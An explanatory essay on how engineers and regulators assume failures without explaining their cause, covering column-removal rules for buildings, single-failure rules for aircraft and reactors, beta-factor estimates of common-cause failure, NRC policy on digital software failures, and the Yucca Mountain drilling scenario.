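The U.S. Department of Defense has more detailed rules, which it last revised in 2024. Its *Design of Buildings to Resist Progressive Collapse* (2009) applies to all the department's new buildings of three or more storeys. The department chose that threshold by estimating casualties. It assumed that losing a column would bring down two bays (the areas of floor between columns) on each storey, with two people in each bay. A three-storey building would then have 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 casualties, the minimum the department had set.

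The department grades buildings by the consequences of a collapse rather than the probability of an attack or accident, because too few collapses are on record to estimate that probability. For an ordinary building, engineers can either use ties and some stronger columns or show that the building can bridge over a missing column. The most important buildings need ties, stronger columns and the missing-column analysis.

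Engineers remove outside columns at the corner, near the middle of the long and short sides, and anywhere else that the layout changes abruptly. At each position, they repeat the analysis for the first storey above ground, the storey below the roof, the storey at mid-height and the storey above any splice or change in column size. In a ten-storey building with a splice at the third storey, they would remove a corner column at the first, fourth, fifth and tenth storeys in separate analyses. They need to remove inside columns only around underground parking or areas that the public can enter freely. This restriction makes sense for bombs and vehicles, but a gas explosion or a construction fault could destroy an inside column anywhere, so the rule partly depends on the cause.

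The analysis that follows is ordinary mechanics. Suppose the missing column carried a load W, and the structure above it behaves like a spring of stiffness k. If the column gave way slowly, the structure would settle by W/k. If it vanishes suddenly, the structure picks up speed and overshoots. At the lowest point, the energy released by the falling load equals the energy stored in the spring:

W × d = ½ × k × d², so d = 2W/k.

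The sudden loss therefore doubles the sag, and a calculation that ignored the motion would underestimate it. Real beams bend permanently and absorb energy, so the factor isn't always two. The department lets engineers increase the loads in a static calculation to allow for the motion, or simulate the motion directly.

Ties also need analysis. When a column is lost, a floor that spanned 6 m may have to span 12 m, which it can survive by sagging like a hammock. The ties must then resist a pull of wL²/8s, where w is the load per metre of length, L is the span and s is the sag. If a strip of floor one metre wide carries 5 kilonewtons per metre and sags by 1.2 m, a tenth of its span, the pull is 5 × 12² / (8 × 1.2) = 75 kilonewtons. The department's 2005 rules let designers put these ties in the beams. Critics pointed out that most steel connections would break before the beams sagged far enough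 to develop the pull, and the department accepted this. Since 2009 it has required the ties to be in the floors, unless designers can show that the connections would hold.

Civilian engineers now have their own standard, ASCE/SEI 76-23, which the American Society of Civil Engineers published in 2023. According to NIST's *New Building Standard Paves the Way for Collapse-Resistant Structures* (2023), it is voluntary, and the initial damage a building must withstand depends on its size, occupancy and use. NIST, the US government's standards laboratory, supplied much of the research. In one simulation, its researchers removed the middle of three columns from a frame and pushed down above the gap until the connections fractured. They also built and destroyed real structures to check their models. Stipulating the loss of the column gave them a well-defined experiment in an area where engineers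 had very little data.

Donald Dusenberry, who chaired the committee that wrote the standard, told Civil Engineering Source (2023) that it is independent of what causes the initial damage. The cause could be a vehicle, a storm, an explosion or a local mistake in design or construction. He also described a conflict with earthquake design, in which engineers prefer strong columns and weaker beams, whereas strong beams are one way to bridge over a missing column. Designing for an assumed loss can therefore make a building more vulnerable to a different hazard, so engineers have to check both.

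### Objections to removing a single column

The 1995 bombing of the Alfred P. Murrah Federal Building in Oklahoma City initially destroyed three columns, as NIST reports, and nearly half the building then collapsed. The collapse, rather than the blast, killed most of the 168 people who died. The attack is one of the main reasons for the American rules, but it did more initial damage than those rules normally assume.

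Critics also argue that the test is less independent of the cause than its supporters say. *Evaluation of Missing Column Analyses in Progressive Collapse Design Codes* (2009) treats the removal of one column as an implicit blast threat, and uses computer models to find what blast would remove it. *Blast-induced progressive collapse of steel moment-resisting frames* describes that threat as a small explosion close to the column. Other events do different damage. According to *Catenary mechanism in steel columns under extreme lateral loading*, a fire may involve one or more entire storeys, and an explosion may remove several members and damage much of the structure around them.

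Even an explosion that destroyed exactly one column would probably damage the structure around it. The military rules assume that the beams remain continuous across the gap, but a blast that strong could damage them too. STRUCTURE magazine's *Designing for the Unforeseeable* calls the detailed study of "a singular immaculate column removal that will never occur as assumed" a waste of engineering effort and recommends simple calculations of force and energy instead.

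The usual reply is that the test measures robustness and doesn't predict an attack. The U.S. Department of Defense says that its collapse rules are not meant to prevent the initial damage. If it knows of a specific explosive threat, designers must strengthen the building against that threat as well as meet those rules. The department also strengthens the outer columns of its most important buildings, partly to make it less likely that one event destroys two of them.

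This reply seems right about the purpose of the test. A building that can carry its load around a gap is more likely to survive many kinds of damage, including some very different from the assumed kind. But the result doesn't establish a limit on the harm. Two buildings might both survive the loss of any one column while only one of them survives the loss of two, and engineers would have to remove a second column to find the difference.

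There are other ways to respond to the objections. AISC's *Progressive collapse basics* notes that strengthening individual members can help prevent a disproportionate collapse, as can providing alternative routes for the load. According to Engineering News-Record's *Historic standard expected to end debate on disproportionate collapse*, ASCE/SEI 76-23 includes methods for specific threats as well as methods that ignore the cause. Michael Mudlock, the committee's secretary, told the magazine that the older federal guides "are not based on hard science". That is a fair criticism of the choice to assume the loss of one column, which was not based on a calculation of likely damage, but a less fair criticism of the structural analysis that follows.

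### Single failures in aircraft

In 2024, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, revised section 25.1309, its main rule on the safety of airliner systems. A catastrophic failure condition is one that would kill many people and usually destroy the aircraft. The rule now requires that any such condition be extremely improbable, which FAA guidance puts at about one in a billion flight hours or less, and that it not result from a single failure.

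The second requirement applies however small the probability of failure is. If the failure of one valve would bring down the aircraft, the manufacturer can't justify the design by calculating that the valve almost never fails. Before 2024, the section contained only the probability requirement, but engineers following FAA guidance already assumed any single failure regardless of its probability, and the European rules already banned designs in which a single failure would be catastrophic.

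The ban is a sensible precaution against mistakes in the calculation. Nobody can test a valve for a billion hours, so its failure rate has to come from a model, which may omit the cause that matters. Engineers can apply the ban without that rate because they assume that the valve has failed. They then have to work out what the failure does to the aircraft, including what other systems lose and whether the pilots can cope.

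It does not help to assume a failure if engineers underestimate its effects. For example, the sensor fault behind the Boeing 737 MAX crashes could make the flight control software push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing hadn't classed this as catastrophic, partly because it expected pilots to recognise the problem and respond quickly, so the rule against catastrophic single failures didn't lead it to add a second sensor.

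Engineers normally have to assume only one failure, but the 2024 rule goes further where a fault can remain hidden for more than one flight. Suppose a backup valve can stick without anyone noticing, and the aircraft crashes if the main valve then fails. The manufacturer must show that adding more protection is impractical, and that a crash would still be a remote possibility if the backup had already stuck. It must also keep the chance of the hidden failure to 1 in 1,000 or less. If the main valve fails once in a million flight hours, the combined rate is 0.001 × 0.000001, or one in a billion per flight hour. This part of the rule mixes the two methods, because engineers assume the hidden fault for one calculation and estimate its probability for another.

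### Engine fragments that nothing stops

In a jet engine, heavy metal discs hold the spinning blades. The engine's casing must contain a broken blade, but a casing strong enough to contain a burst disc would generally be too heavy. The FAA therefore requires designers to minimise the danger to the aircraft if a disc breaks apart, however reliable the disc is.

Its 1997 guidance describes the fragments to assume. The largest is a third of a disc with part of its blades still attached. Engineers treat it as having infinite energy, which means they assume it cuts through every pipe, cable and unprotected piece of structure in its path without slowing down or changing direction. They may assume that purpose-built shielding or another engine would stop it. Assuming infinite energy saves them from modelling how a fragment tears through a wing, which would be difficult to do reliably.

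The remaining work is mostly geometry. The fragment can leave at any angle around the engine, and up to 3 degrees forwards or backwards of the disc's plane. For each direction, engineers list what the fragment would cut and decide whether the aircraft could still fly and land. After taking all practical precautions, they aim for no more than a 1 in 20 chance that a single large fragment causes a catastrophe. For one disc whose fragment is equally likely to leave in any direction, that allows about 18 degrees of the circle to be catastrophic. The 1 in 20 chance applies once the disc has burst, so it isn't the risk on an ordinary flight.

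These assumptions are pessimistic about the fragment's energy, but the guidance also specifies the size and spread of the pieces, with smaller fragments flying at wider angles, and a real burst might not match it. The main benefit of the assumptions is that they make designers think about where they put things. In 1989, a disc in the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 burst near Sioux City, Iowa, and the debris disabled all three hydraulic systems. Each was a backup for the others, but their pipes ran close enough together for one burst to destroy them all. Designers can find this kind of mistake by assuming a fragment, but not by assuming the loss of one hydraulic system at a time.

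### One failed component in a reactor

Nuclear designers use a similar rule called the single failure criterion. They assume that something has gone wrong at the plant, such as a broken pipe, and that one component needed to deal with it also fails. The remaining equipment must still be able to deal with the problem. If cooling the core takes one pump, the plant needs at least two, or three if the operating rules allow one to be out for maintenance at the time.

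Engineers don't have to explain why the component fails, but they must find the failure that matters most. It might be the failure of a valve or an electrical switch that serves several pumps, in which case adding another pump would not help. Finding it takes detailed knowledge of how the plant's parts are connected.

The US regulations distinguish between active components, such as pumps, and passive ones, such as pipes. Designers must assume passive failures in electrical systems, but the regulations leave open when they must do so in fluid systems. Designers also need to assume only one failure, although several failures caused by a single event count as one. A flood that disables all three pumps should therefore count as a single failure, but engineers who check the components one by one may miss it.

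### Losing power and cooling at once

The 2011 earthquake in Japan cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant off from the electricity grid. The emergency diesel generators started, but the tsunami flooded generators, switchgear and the pumps that carried heat to the sea. Only one emergency generator on the site remained usable. An analyst doing a single-failure analysis would have assumed that one generator was lost and the others still worked.

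In 1988, the NRC began requiring each American nuclear plant to be able to withstand the loss of alternating-current power for a set period, often four or eight hours. The period depended on how reliable the plant's generators were and how soon engineers expected to restore the grid. At Fukushima, the worst-hit reactors were without outside power for more than a week. The 1988 rule was therefore not fully independent of the cause, because its time limit relied on a forecast of how soon power would return.

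The NRC ordered changes in 2012 and made them a permanent regulation in 2019. Companies must now assume that a plant loses all alternating-current power and its normal access to the place where it sends waste heat, usually a river, lake or sea. They must keep the core, the containment building and the spent fuel pool safe, first with equipment already in the plant, then with portable pumps and generators, and finally with help from elsewhere. They must be able to do this indefinitely or until the plant's own systems can take over, rather than for a fixed number of hours.

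Analysts calculate how much water the plant needs and how soon, and the calculation is the same whatever caused the loss. One day after shutdown, a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power still gives off about 15 megawatts. Heating a kilogram of cold water and boiling it away takes about 2.6 megajoules, so removing that heat by boiling would use nearly 6 kilograms of water a second, or about 20 tonnes an hour. The crew need to connect a pump that can deliver this before the water already in the plant runs out.

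The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Severe Accident Analysis* (2022) describes an international consensus that designers of new plants should consider severe accidents, and that owners of existing plants should look for reasonably practicable improvements. British companies use severe accident analysis to identify extra equipment and prepare emergency plans. They may give this equipment a lower safety grade than equipment for design basis faults, but they must still maintain it.

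However, the cause still affects whether the response will work. The US industry's planning guide generally lets a company assume that the plant's batteries are available at the start, although the tsunami disabled batteries at Fukushima too. The 2019 regulation also requires companies to protect the portable equipment only against natural events as large as those in the plant's original design basis. NRC staff had proposed using newer estimates of floods and earthquakes, but the Commission removed that requirement. Many companies had already checked their plans against the newer estimates. Where a company has not, a flood larger than the plant was designed for could cut off the power and ruin the pumps the crew would need.

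## Assumed probabilities for failures nobody can explain in advance

Engineers who foresee a shared cause, such as a flood that reaches every pump, can add it to the fault tree. But redundant parts also fail together for reasons that nobody thought of. A technician may miscalibrate two sensors in the same way, or two relays may come from the same bad batch. The single failure criterion doesn't cover these failures, because engineers who apply it assume that the other copy still works. Analysts therefore stipulate a probability that all the copies fail at once, without specifying a cause.

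### The beta factor

Suppose a reactor has two protection channels, either of which can shut it down alone. Each channel has a probability q = 0.001 of failing on demand, meaning when the plant needs it. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001, or once in a million demands.

But identical channels are rarely independent. They share a design, an age, a maintenance crew and often a room, so if one has failed, the other is more likely to have failed too. If the second channel failed in 10 per cent of the cases where the first did, instead of 0.1 per cent, both would fail about once in 10,000 demands.

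The beta factor, written β, is the share of a part's failures that analysts assume will strike all the copies at once. They treat the remaining failures as independent. For two channels, the result is:

probability that both fail = βq + [(1 − β)q]²

With β = 0.1, this comes to 0.0001 + 0.00000081, or about 0.0001. The pair is about a hundred times more likely to fail than it would be if the channels failed independently. For three channels, any one of which is enough, the squared term is cubed instead.

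| β | Both of two channels fail | All of three channels fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | Once in 1,000,000 demands | Once in 1,000,000,000 |
| 0.01 | Once in 91,000 | Once in 100,000 |
| 0.1 | Once in 9,900 | Once in 10,000 |
| 0.2 | Once in 5,000 | Once in 5,000 |
| 1 | Once in 1,000 | Once in 1,000 |

At β = 0.1, a third channel improves the result by less than 1 per cent, compared with a thousandfold if the failures were independent. The shared term is larger than the independent term whenever β is above about 0.001, so analysts can be fairly sure that it dominates even if they know β only roughly. To make the system much safer, designers have to improve the channels or make them less alike.

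The formula somewhat understates the benefit of extra channels, since a shared cause might leave one of them working. Offshore oil and gas engineers allow for this with a refinement called the PDS method. NRC's *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability* lists the method's multipliers for the shared term. When any one channel is enough, the multiplier is 0.5 for three channels and 0.17 for six. At β = 0.1, six channels would therefore all fail about once in 59,000 demands, which is still a small improvement for four extra channels. If two of three channels must agree before the system acts, the multiplier is 2, because losing any two disables it.

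### Where the values come from

The PDS handbook gives β as 0.07 for ordinary industrial controllers, 0.05 for programmable safety systems and 0.03 for hardwired ones. These values are based partly on expert judgement. The US Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) has proposed 0.05 for digital components generally. It derived this figure by pooling data from several sources, and intends it only for designers who follow EPRI's own engineering framework.

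Engineers who use the international standard IEC 61508 work out a value for each design by scoring its measures against shared failures, such as keeping the copies physically apart, and taking account of how often and how thoroughly the system tests itself. The scoring covers only hardware and relies on engineering judgement because field data are scarce. In a case study of a reactor trip system, another method produced values of 0.1694 and 0.2132, but four significant figures are hard to justify when nobody has the data to check even the first.

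Assigning a probability to common-cause failure is difficult partly because it is unclear what to count. EPRI examined 49 events in digital safety systems at American nuclear plants between 1987 and 2006. In 27 of them, redundant channels shared the same defect, but none of the 49 disabled a whole safety system. The record therefore contains 27 examples if a shared defect counts, and none if a whole system must fail. Neither count is enough to estimate β, which also requires the number of individual failures.

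Plants often cannot explain digital equipment failures even after they happen. In an industry database of these failures, the Idaho researchers found no identified cause for 433 of 489 hardware-related events, or for 109 of 178 software-related ones. The database also doesn't record how many demands the software has faced, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it. *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (Liu, Ma and Lane, 2026) also points to limited experience and inconsistent classification of failures.

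### What a fixed value hides

An earlier study for the NRC shows how far an assumed β can determine the answer. Its analysts calculated how often a digital system that triggers emergency cooling would be unavailable. They had no suitable data on common-cause failures, so they tried three values:

| Assumed β | Probability that the system is unavailable |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0000017 |
| 0.1 | 0.000019 |
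| 0.2 | 0.000042 |

A twentyfold increase in β made the result about 25 times worse. The calculation covered processors, memory and input modules in detail, but choosing a different β could have changed the result more than refining most of those details.

This dominance is useful because a company can't claim one failure in a billion demands just by adding copies. But it also hides real differences. Suppose one plant puts two identical channels in the same cabinet, and another buys its channels from different manufacturers and puts them in separate rooms. If analysts assume β = 0.1 for both plants, the safety cases will report the same reliability.

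Scoring the design partly corrects this. If the second plant gets a β of 0.02 for separation and diversity (using parts that work differently), its two channels fail together about a fifth as often. Designers then get credit for separating the channels, though the amount depends on the scoring rules. NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), which NRC staff use to review digital safety systems, mentions a 2010 method for scoring diversity, but warns that nobody has benchmarked it and that companies should not use it as their only evidence.

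### The same software in every channel

Two copies of a hardware component usually wear out at different times. Software instead fails when some situation triggers a design fault already in the program, and if every channel runs the same program on the same inputs, every channel fails. Analysts commonly set β to 1 for identical software. The formula then gives 0.001 for two channels or for ten, so redundancy gives no protection against this kind of fault.

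A lower value may be justified if the programs or their inputs differ, but analysts have little evidence about how much lower. The failure probability q is also uncertain. An EPRI paper describes a disagreement between engineers, who generally hold that nobody can quantify the probability of a design error, and risk analysts, who estimate it from data, models or judgement. Both are partly right, because the program will certainly fail if the trigger occurs, but as far as anyone at the plant can tell, it is a matter of chance whether the next emergency will contain the trigger. Some analysts use a generic figure of 1 failure in 10,000 demands for software when they have no better one.

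### The American rule on common software failures

American regulators were worried about common-cause failures before reactors had digital protection. In 1969 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, asked reactor manufacturers to examine their designs for such failures. Software made the problem more pressing, and in April 1993 the NRC staff proposed a policy in SECY-93-087. The Commission approved a modified version that July.

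*Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (Dorman, 2022) describes the 1993 policy, which required companies to assume that a common-cause failure in the digital system occurred alongside each event in the plant's accident analysis. If that failure could disable a safety function, they had to provide a different means of protection that was unlikely to fail for the same reason. They also had to provide separate displays and manual controls in the main control room.

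The policy exists because traditional design analysis can't predict how likely these failures are, but engineers can still work out what would happen if one occurred. The Commission placed common-cause software failures beyond the design basis, so companies may use best-estimate methods to analyse the consequences. They stipulate that the protection system fails, then use realistic temperatures, pressures and power levels for the rest of the plant.

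Under the NRC guidance, a company can accept the failure without adding equipment if the consequences stay within limits. For events expected during the plant's life, the radiation dose must not exceed 10 per cent of the guideline value, and the reactor's cooling circuit must stay intact. For rarer accidents, the dose may reach the full guideline value, but the cooling circuit and the containment must stay intact.

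Companies must also analyse false actuation, where the software acts when it shouldn't. A partial response can be worse than none, because operators may take longer to discover the problem if one part of the emergency cooling starts and the display wrongly shows success.

A company can avoid assuming a common failure if it shows that the system contains enough diversity, or tests the system so thoroughly that no hidden design fault could remain. Testing can remove the assumption only for very simple devices, because it must cover every possible combination and sequence of inputs and every path through the program. A device with 10 on/off inputs has a manageable 1,024 combinations, but one with 64 has about 18 billion billion, which would take more than 580,000 years to test at a million a second, even without testing the sequences.

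### Setting the probability to one

In SECY-22-0076, signed by Dorman, the NRC staff proposed letting companies use risk calculations to show that they didn't need a separate automatic system. The Commission approved the proposal with edits (Veil, 2023, *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*). The industry had also asked for more flexibility over the manual controls, but the staff opposed this. The final policy lets a company propose another approach if its plant design is equally safe.

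The staff put the new policy into practice in May 2024 in Revision 9 of Branch Technical Position 7-19, the current guidance. A company can calculate the plant's risk twice, first with the probability of the common failure set to 0 and then with it set to 1. The failure is not "risk significant" if the change from 0 to 1 raises the frequency of core damage by less than one in a million a year, and the frequency of a large early release of radioactive material by less than one in ten million a year. If the failure is not risk significant and the company also shows that the plant keeps adequate safety margins and defence in depth, ordinary design and checking are enough.

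Suppose the plant needs the digital system once in 100 years, and its other equipment and operators would then fail to prevent core damage once in 20,000 times. The increase is:

0.01 × 1 × 0.00005 = 0.0000005 a year, or half the limit for core damage.

If the other defences failed once in 1,000 times, the increase would be ten times the limit. For the systems most important to safety, Dorman ruled out lowering this figure by arguing that the software is very well designed and fails only once in 10,000 demands, because the staff had too little experience to trust such numbers and had more confidence in bounding values. The 2024 guidance allows a conservative probability below 1, but only if the company justifies it and shows that the plant still has adequate defence in depth.

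If the company sets the probability to 1, it no longer has to defend a guess about software. It again assumes that the failure happens, and the remaining uncertainty is about the other defences, for which it often has better data. However, the calculation must include everything the software failure would affect. If the same fault blanks the operators' displays, the original risk model's figure for their chance of responding correctly no longer applies.

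The requirement for diversity may loosen further. According to the NRC's *Digital Instrumentation and Controls Research*, the staff are studying whether they could accept evidence from a systematic hazard analysis instead.

### British limits on claimed reliability

Under ONR's 2014 principles, as revised in 2020, a company should generally not claim that common-cause failure will defeat a system less than once in 100,000 demands. ONR judges this to be the best claim that data and analysis could support for a simple system. It suggests limits of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000 for more complex or novel systems. The rule isn't specific to computers, but a single computer-based protection system is rarely simple, so one of these stricter limits would normally be more appropriate.

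ONR's general limit prevents a kind of overclaiming that the beta factor allows. If each channel fails once in 100,000 demands and β is 0.1, the formula gives one shared failure in a million demands. The limit would cap the claim at one in 100,000, however reliable the individual channels were.

The amount of testing required shows why a limit of about this size is reasonable. Engineers would need about 300,000 realistic tests without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that a system fails less than once in 100,000 demands. They would need about 3,000 to be equally confident that it fails less than once in 1,000. ONR accepts that better data might one day support a stronger claim in exceptional cases.

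A company that needs higher reliability should provide at least two independent safety measures. For example, if a computer-based system fails once in 10,000 demands and a hardwired one fails once in 1,000, both would fail together once in 10 million demands, provided that they are independent. Companies can't assume this independence, because ONR expects them to address common causes of failure between diverse parts as well as identical ones. Both systems might depend on the same sensor, or on the same mistaken idea of what the reactor will do.

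### The objection that these numbers are conventions

Nobody has measured most of these figures. Analysts often choose 0.1 because it is a convenient round number, and ONR describes its limit as a judgement. Critics can fairly object that people learn little about the plant from a calculation dominated by such a number.

The usual reply is that leaving the number out is also a convention. Multiplying the channels' failure probabilities assumes that β is exactly zero, which is hard to defend when so many recorded events involved a defect in more than one channel. If the true value for the two channels is 0.05, assuming zero understates the chance of losing both by a factor of about 50, whereas assuming 0.1 overstates it by a factor of only about 2.

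This is a convincing argument against zero, but it does not show that 0.1 is right or even pessimistic. For identical software, 0.1 is probably far too low. An assumed β is a good reason to reject an extravagant claim of reliability, but it gives little reason to prefer one design to another when they differ by less than the uncertainty in β.

Assuming too high a probability can also do harm if it leads a company to add an unnecessary second protection system. The two systems may send conflicting commands to the same valve, so designers may add a device to set which command takes priority. If both systems depend on that device, a fault in it could disable both.

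## When an assumed failure is justified

Engineers and regulators have assumed missing columns, toppling casks and simultaneous software failures without explaining how these would come about. Whether such an assumption is justified depends on why they made it and what they use it to decide.

### Uncertainty and convenience

In the Safety Case Forum's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015), British nuclear operators give uncertainty and convenience as the two main reasons for erring on the safe side.

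Engineers at a site with dozens of sealed radioactive sources can assume that every source is as strong as the strongest, and analyse one case instead of dozens. They do this for convenience, since they could assess each source separately. If the assumption leads to costly precautions for weak sources, they can drop it and do the separate assessments.

Uncertainty can justify a pessimistic assumption. Suppose a tank holds radioactive liquid of varying strength, and an accident with average liquid would give a worker slightly less than 20 millisieverts, a threshold for full design basis analysis. A stronger batch could exceed the threshold. The strongest might even generate enough heat to warm itself, which could cause accidents that nobody would find by analysing average liquid. The engineers therefore need better evidence about the liquid before they can drop a pessimistic assumption, even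 if it has become expensive.

The two reasons for assuming a failure therefore justify different uses of the test result. If engineers assumed the failure for convenience, they can stop once the plant passes, but if the plant does not pass, a fuller analysis might reverse the result. If they assumed it because of uncertainty, a failed test may be the best information anyone has, and it should affect the design. The Safety Case Forum admits that it is sometimes unclear which reason applies.

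The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gives a similar history in SSG-2, its safety guide on deterministic analysis. Early reactor analysts used pessimistic models throughout, partly to simplify the work and partly to make up for gaps in their knowledge of the physics.

### Drilling into Yucca Mountain

The US government planned to bury spent reactor fuel under Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The waste would stay dangerous for many thousands of years, and someone might drill into it by accident after everyone had forgotten it was there. In 1995 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, found no scientific basis for predicting such intrusions far into the future. According to *National Academy of Sciences Research Council Issues Recommendations on Yucca Mountain* (1995), the committee acknowledged that nobody can predict scientifically where future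 people will live or how they will act. It recommended testing the repository against a specified drilling event instead.

NRC's *Disposal of High-Level Radioactive Wastes in a Proposed Geologic Repository* (2001) explains that a 1992 law required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to base its Yucca Mountain standards on the academy's recommendations, and required the NRC to make its own rules consistent with the EPA's.

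The EPA explained its choice in the Federal Register (2001) by comparing Yucca Mountain with the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a repository in New Mexico. People drill for oil, gas and minerals around the New Mexico site, so the EPA based the intrusion scenario there on current and past practice. Yucca Mountain has few known resources apart from groundwater, so the EPA specified a simplified scenario. NRC's *Human intrusion scenario* lists seven assumptions that the Department of Energy must make:

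| Assumption | Likely effect on the result |
|---|---|
| One crew drills one hole, looking for groundwater | Leaves out repeated drilling |
| The hole passes through a degraded waste package and into the aquifer | Gives the waste a direct route to the water |
| The crew uses today's local drilling methods | Avoids guesses about future technology |
| Nobody seals the hole carefully, and it decays naturally | Leaves the route open for longer |
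| No solid particles of waste fall down the hole | Reduces the release |
| Only material that water carries to the aquifer counts | Leaves out waste that the drill brings to the surface |
| No unlikely natural event adds to the release | Reduces the release |

The department then calculates the annual dose to a hypothetical person who lives in the area and is more exposed than most. Under the 2001 rules the limit was 0.15 millisieverts (15 millirem), the same as for an undisturbed repository and about a twentieth of what an average American receives from natural sources. In an early version of the dose rule, NRC's *Human Intrusion Scenario*, the department also had to work out when drillers could first go through a decayed package without noticing. If that date fell more than 10,000 years after disposal, no dose limit applied, and the department only had to report the result in its environmental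 impact statement.

The test measures how well the rest of the repository protects people after a drill has breached one package. It gives no probability of drilling, because the rules supply none, but it can still put an upper bound on the risk. As with common software failures, analysts can set the unknown probability to its maximum of 1, so the expected dose from one hole can't exceed the dose they calculate.

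This argument fails for repeated drilling, because the number of holes has no such ceiling. If ten holes each gave the same person 0.1 millisieverts a year, each would meet the limit, but together they would give 1 millisievert, nearly seven times the limit.

Much of the criticism concerned the dose standard and the time limit rather than the drilling scenario. Thomas Pigford, a member of the 1995 committee, cited studies that projected doses of about 1 rem (10 millisieverts) a year from the repository, and calculated that this would give a local resident a 1 in 30 lifetime chance of cancer. The academy had suggested assessing the repository up to the time of the highest dose, which could be up to a million years away. The EPA kept the 10,000-year limit, partly because it thought nobody could reliably model human exposure beyond that.

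A federal appeals court rejected the 10,000-year limit in 2004 because it departed from the academy's advice. The NRC revised the dose rule in March 2009, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2013). The rule now also limits the annual dose from drilling to 1 millisievert for the period from 10,000 to a million years.

### Six conditions

Existing guidance supports much of what an assumed failure should have to satisfy, though the list of six conditions is a synthesis:

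| Condition | Basis |
|---|---|
| Nobody can analyse the mechanism well enough for the decision, or the analysis would not change it | IAEA and Safety Case Forum |
| The assumed case bounds the cases it replaces | ONR |
| The protection works in the same way whatever the cause | Synthesis, extending ONR's approach to severe accidents |
| The resulting measures don't add comparable risk or cost | Synthesis, extending the Safety Case Forum's warnings about pessimism |
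| The safety case labels the failure as an assumption | Safety Case Forum and IAEA |
| Engineers still analyse and prevent known mechanisms, and state what evidence would reopen the assumption | ONR for the analysis, prevention and regular review; synthesis for stating the evidence in advance |

### Whether analysis could settle the matter

It is easy to claim that nobody can analyse a failure. The Safety Case Forum describes a store of radioactive packages that generate heat and need ventilation. Safety assessors asked specialists whether the packages would release material if the ventilation failed. Four weeks later, the specialists replied that they couldn't prove a release was impossible, so the assessors assumed one. Several weeks later, they found that the store would need another fan with a separate electricity supply and its own generator, restrictions on maintenance, and an emergency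 procedure that staff would practise every year.

They went back only then to the specialists, who had put very little effort into the question. The specialists had ignored heat loss by conduction, had not considered in detail what temperature would cause a release, and had assumed that nobody would ever restore the ventilation. A more detailed analysis showed that no release could reasonably occur.

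The Forum then changes the scenario so that a release would do little harm and the store would pass without modifications. In that case the assessors can leave the question open, because either answer would lead to the same decision. They would overestimate the risk, but for this purpose that wouldn't matter.

At Yucca Mountain, the EPA had better reasons for giving up on predicting human behaviour. Geologists can use about two million years of evidence to estimate how often earthquakes and other natural events occur, but there is no similar record of human behaviour, and 10,000 years is twice as long as recorded history. The EPA could have extrapolated from present drilling rates, but only by assuming that people would go on drilling in much the same way for hundreds of generations, and more calculation would not have made that assumption any safer.

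### Whether the assumed case is bad enough

An assumed failure needs to be bounding only if it stands in for other failures. The Yucca Mountain scenario does not bound human intrusion in general, because it assumes a single borehole drilled in search of water and doesn't represent several boreholes or mining. It also leaves out the dose to the drillers, who might handle waste that the drill brought up. If the repository passes, the department can conclude only that the repository would withstand one borehole of this kind.

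Always assuming the worst case that analysts can find can be a poor substitute for considering many ordinary ones. The Safety Case Forum gives figures for 10,000 consignments of waste, with an average activity of 0.3 gigabecquerels (GBq, a unit of radioactivity). Of these, 99 per cent are at or below 3.4 GBq, and the strongest so far is 29 GBq. If a 3.4 GBq consignment would give a worker a dose of 19 millisieverts in an accident, the strongest would give about 160. Assuming 29 GBq for every consignment would impose strict precautions on thousands of weak ones, but assuming 3.4 GBq would leave about 100 uncovered.

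The Forum suggests using two bounding cases, one for the strongest 1 per cent and another for the rest. If staff know which containers are in the top group, they can protect those containers with an extra measure that would be impractical for all 10,000.

A bounding case doesn't have to be realistic. ONR sometimes lets analysts combine conditions from several similar accidents, even if those conditions could never physically occur together, as long as the same safety measures protect against all of the accidents.

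### Whether the protection depends on the cause

ONR uses the example of a container that might fall while being moved. If the company shows that the container would survive the fall, it can assume the worst drop to cover every cause. If it instead wants to show that the container won't fall, assuming a drop is not enough, because it needs separate measures against operator mistakes, control faults and mechanical failures.

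Assuming a failure works well for severe accidents at nuclear plants. ONR observes in its 2026 draft that many sequences tend to end in a small number of severe states, so designers can plan for those states rather than for each cause.

However, protection can seem independent of the cause when it isn't. *Limitations and Uncertainties in the Analysis of Major External and Internal Hazards* (Macleod and Thompson, 2015) describes a flood at the Le Blayais nuclear plant in France in December 1999. The designers had overlooked the combination of high tide, storm surge and wind-driven waves that overwhelmed the sea walls. Water came in at about 30,000 cubic metres an hour, far too much for the staff to manage. Drainage pumps that could cope with a burst pipe would have been almost useless. As with the storage tank, engineers who assume "a flood" also have to assume how fast the water arrives.

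Some causes of failure would not change the protection at Yucca Mountain, but others would. The rock and the aquifer would slow the waste in the same way whether people drilled for water or copper. But a mine shaft would be much wider than a borehole, and people might carry the waste out through it, in which case the aquifer would not protect them.

### Whether the precautions are worth it

Assuming a failure can do more harm than good, for example if it leads to extra maintenance that exposes workers to radiation. Engineers often can't tell in advance whether it will. The assessors at the ventilated store spent weeks working through the consequences of their assumption before they learned that it would require a fan and a generator. They should have treated the assumption as provisional and gone back to the specialists as soon as they saw the cost.

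A company could abuse this condition by calling every inconvenient assumption too expensive. What it can do instead depends on which of the two reasons for conservatism applies. If it made the assumption for convenience, it can replace it with a proper analysis. If it made the assumption because nobody knows the answer, the expense is not evidence that the failure won't happen, so the company has to argue that the precaution itself would be unreasonable. ONR accepts that pessimism can mislead designers, but it still expects companies to do the pessimistic analysis.

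The drilling test at Yucca Mountain requires little more than an extra calculation if the repository passes. If the repository failed, the government might have to redesign it or look for another site, and the lenient and severe assumptions in the scenario would matter much more.

### Whether readers can see the assumption

The IAEA wants analysts to distinguish failures that an accident causes from failures that they add themselves. They might add a failure to be conservative, to test defence in depth, or to cover a set of similar events with one analysis. The Safety Case Forum also asks authors to identify their conservative assumptions, because an assumption that seemed harmless may cause problems later, when people have forgotten it was made.

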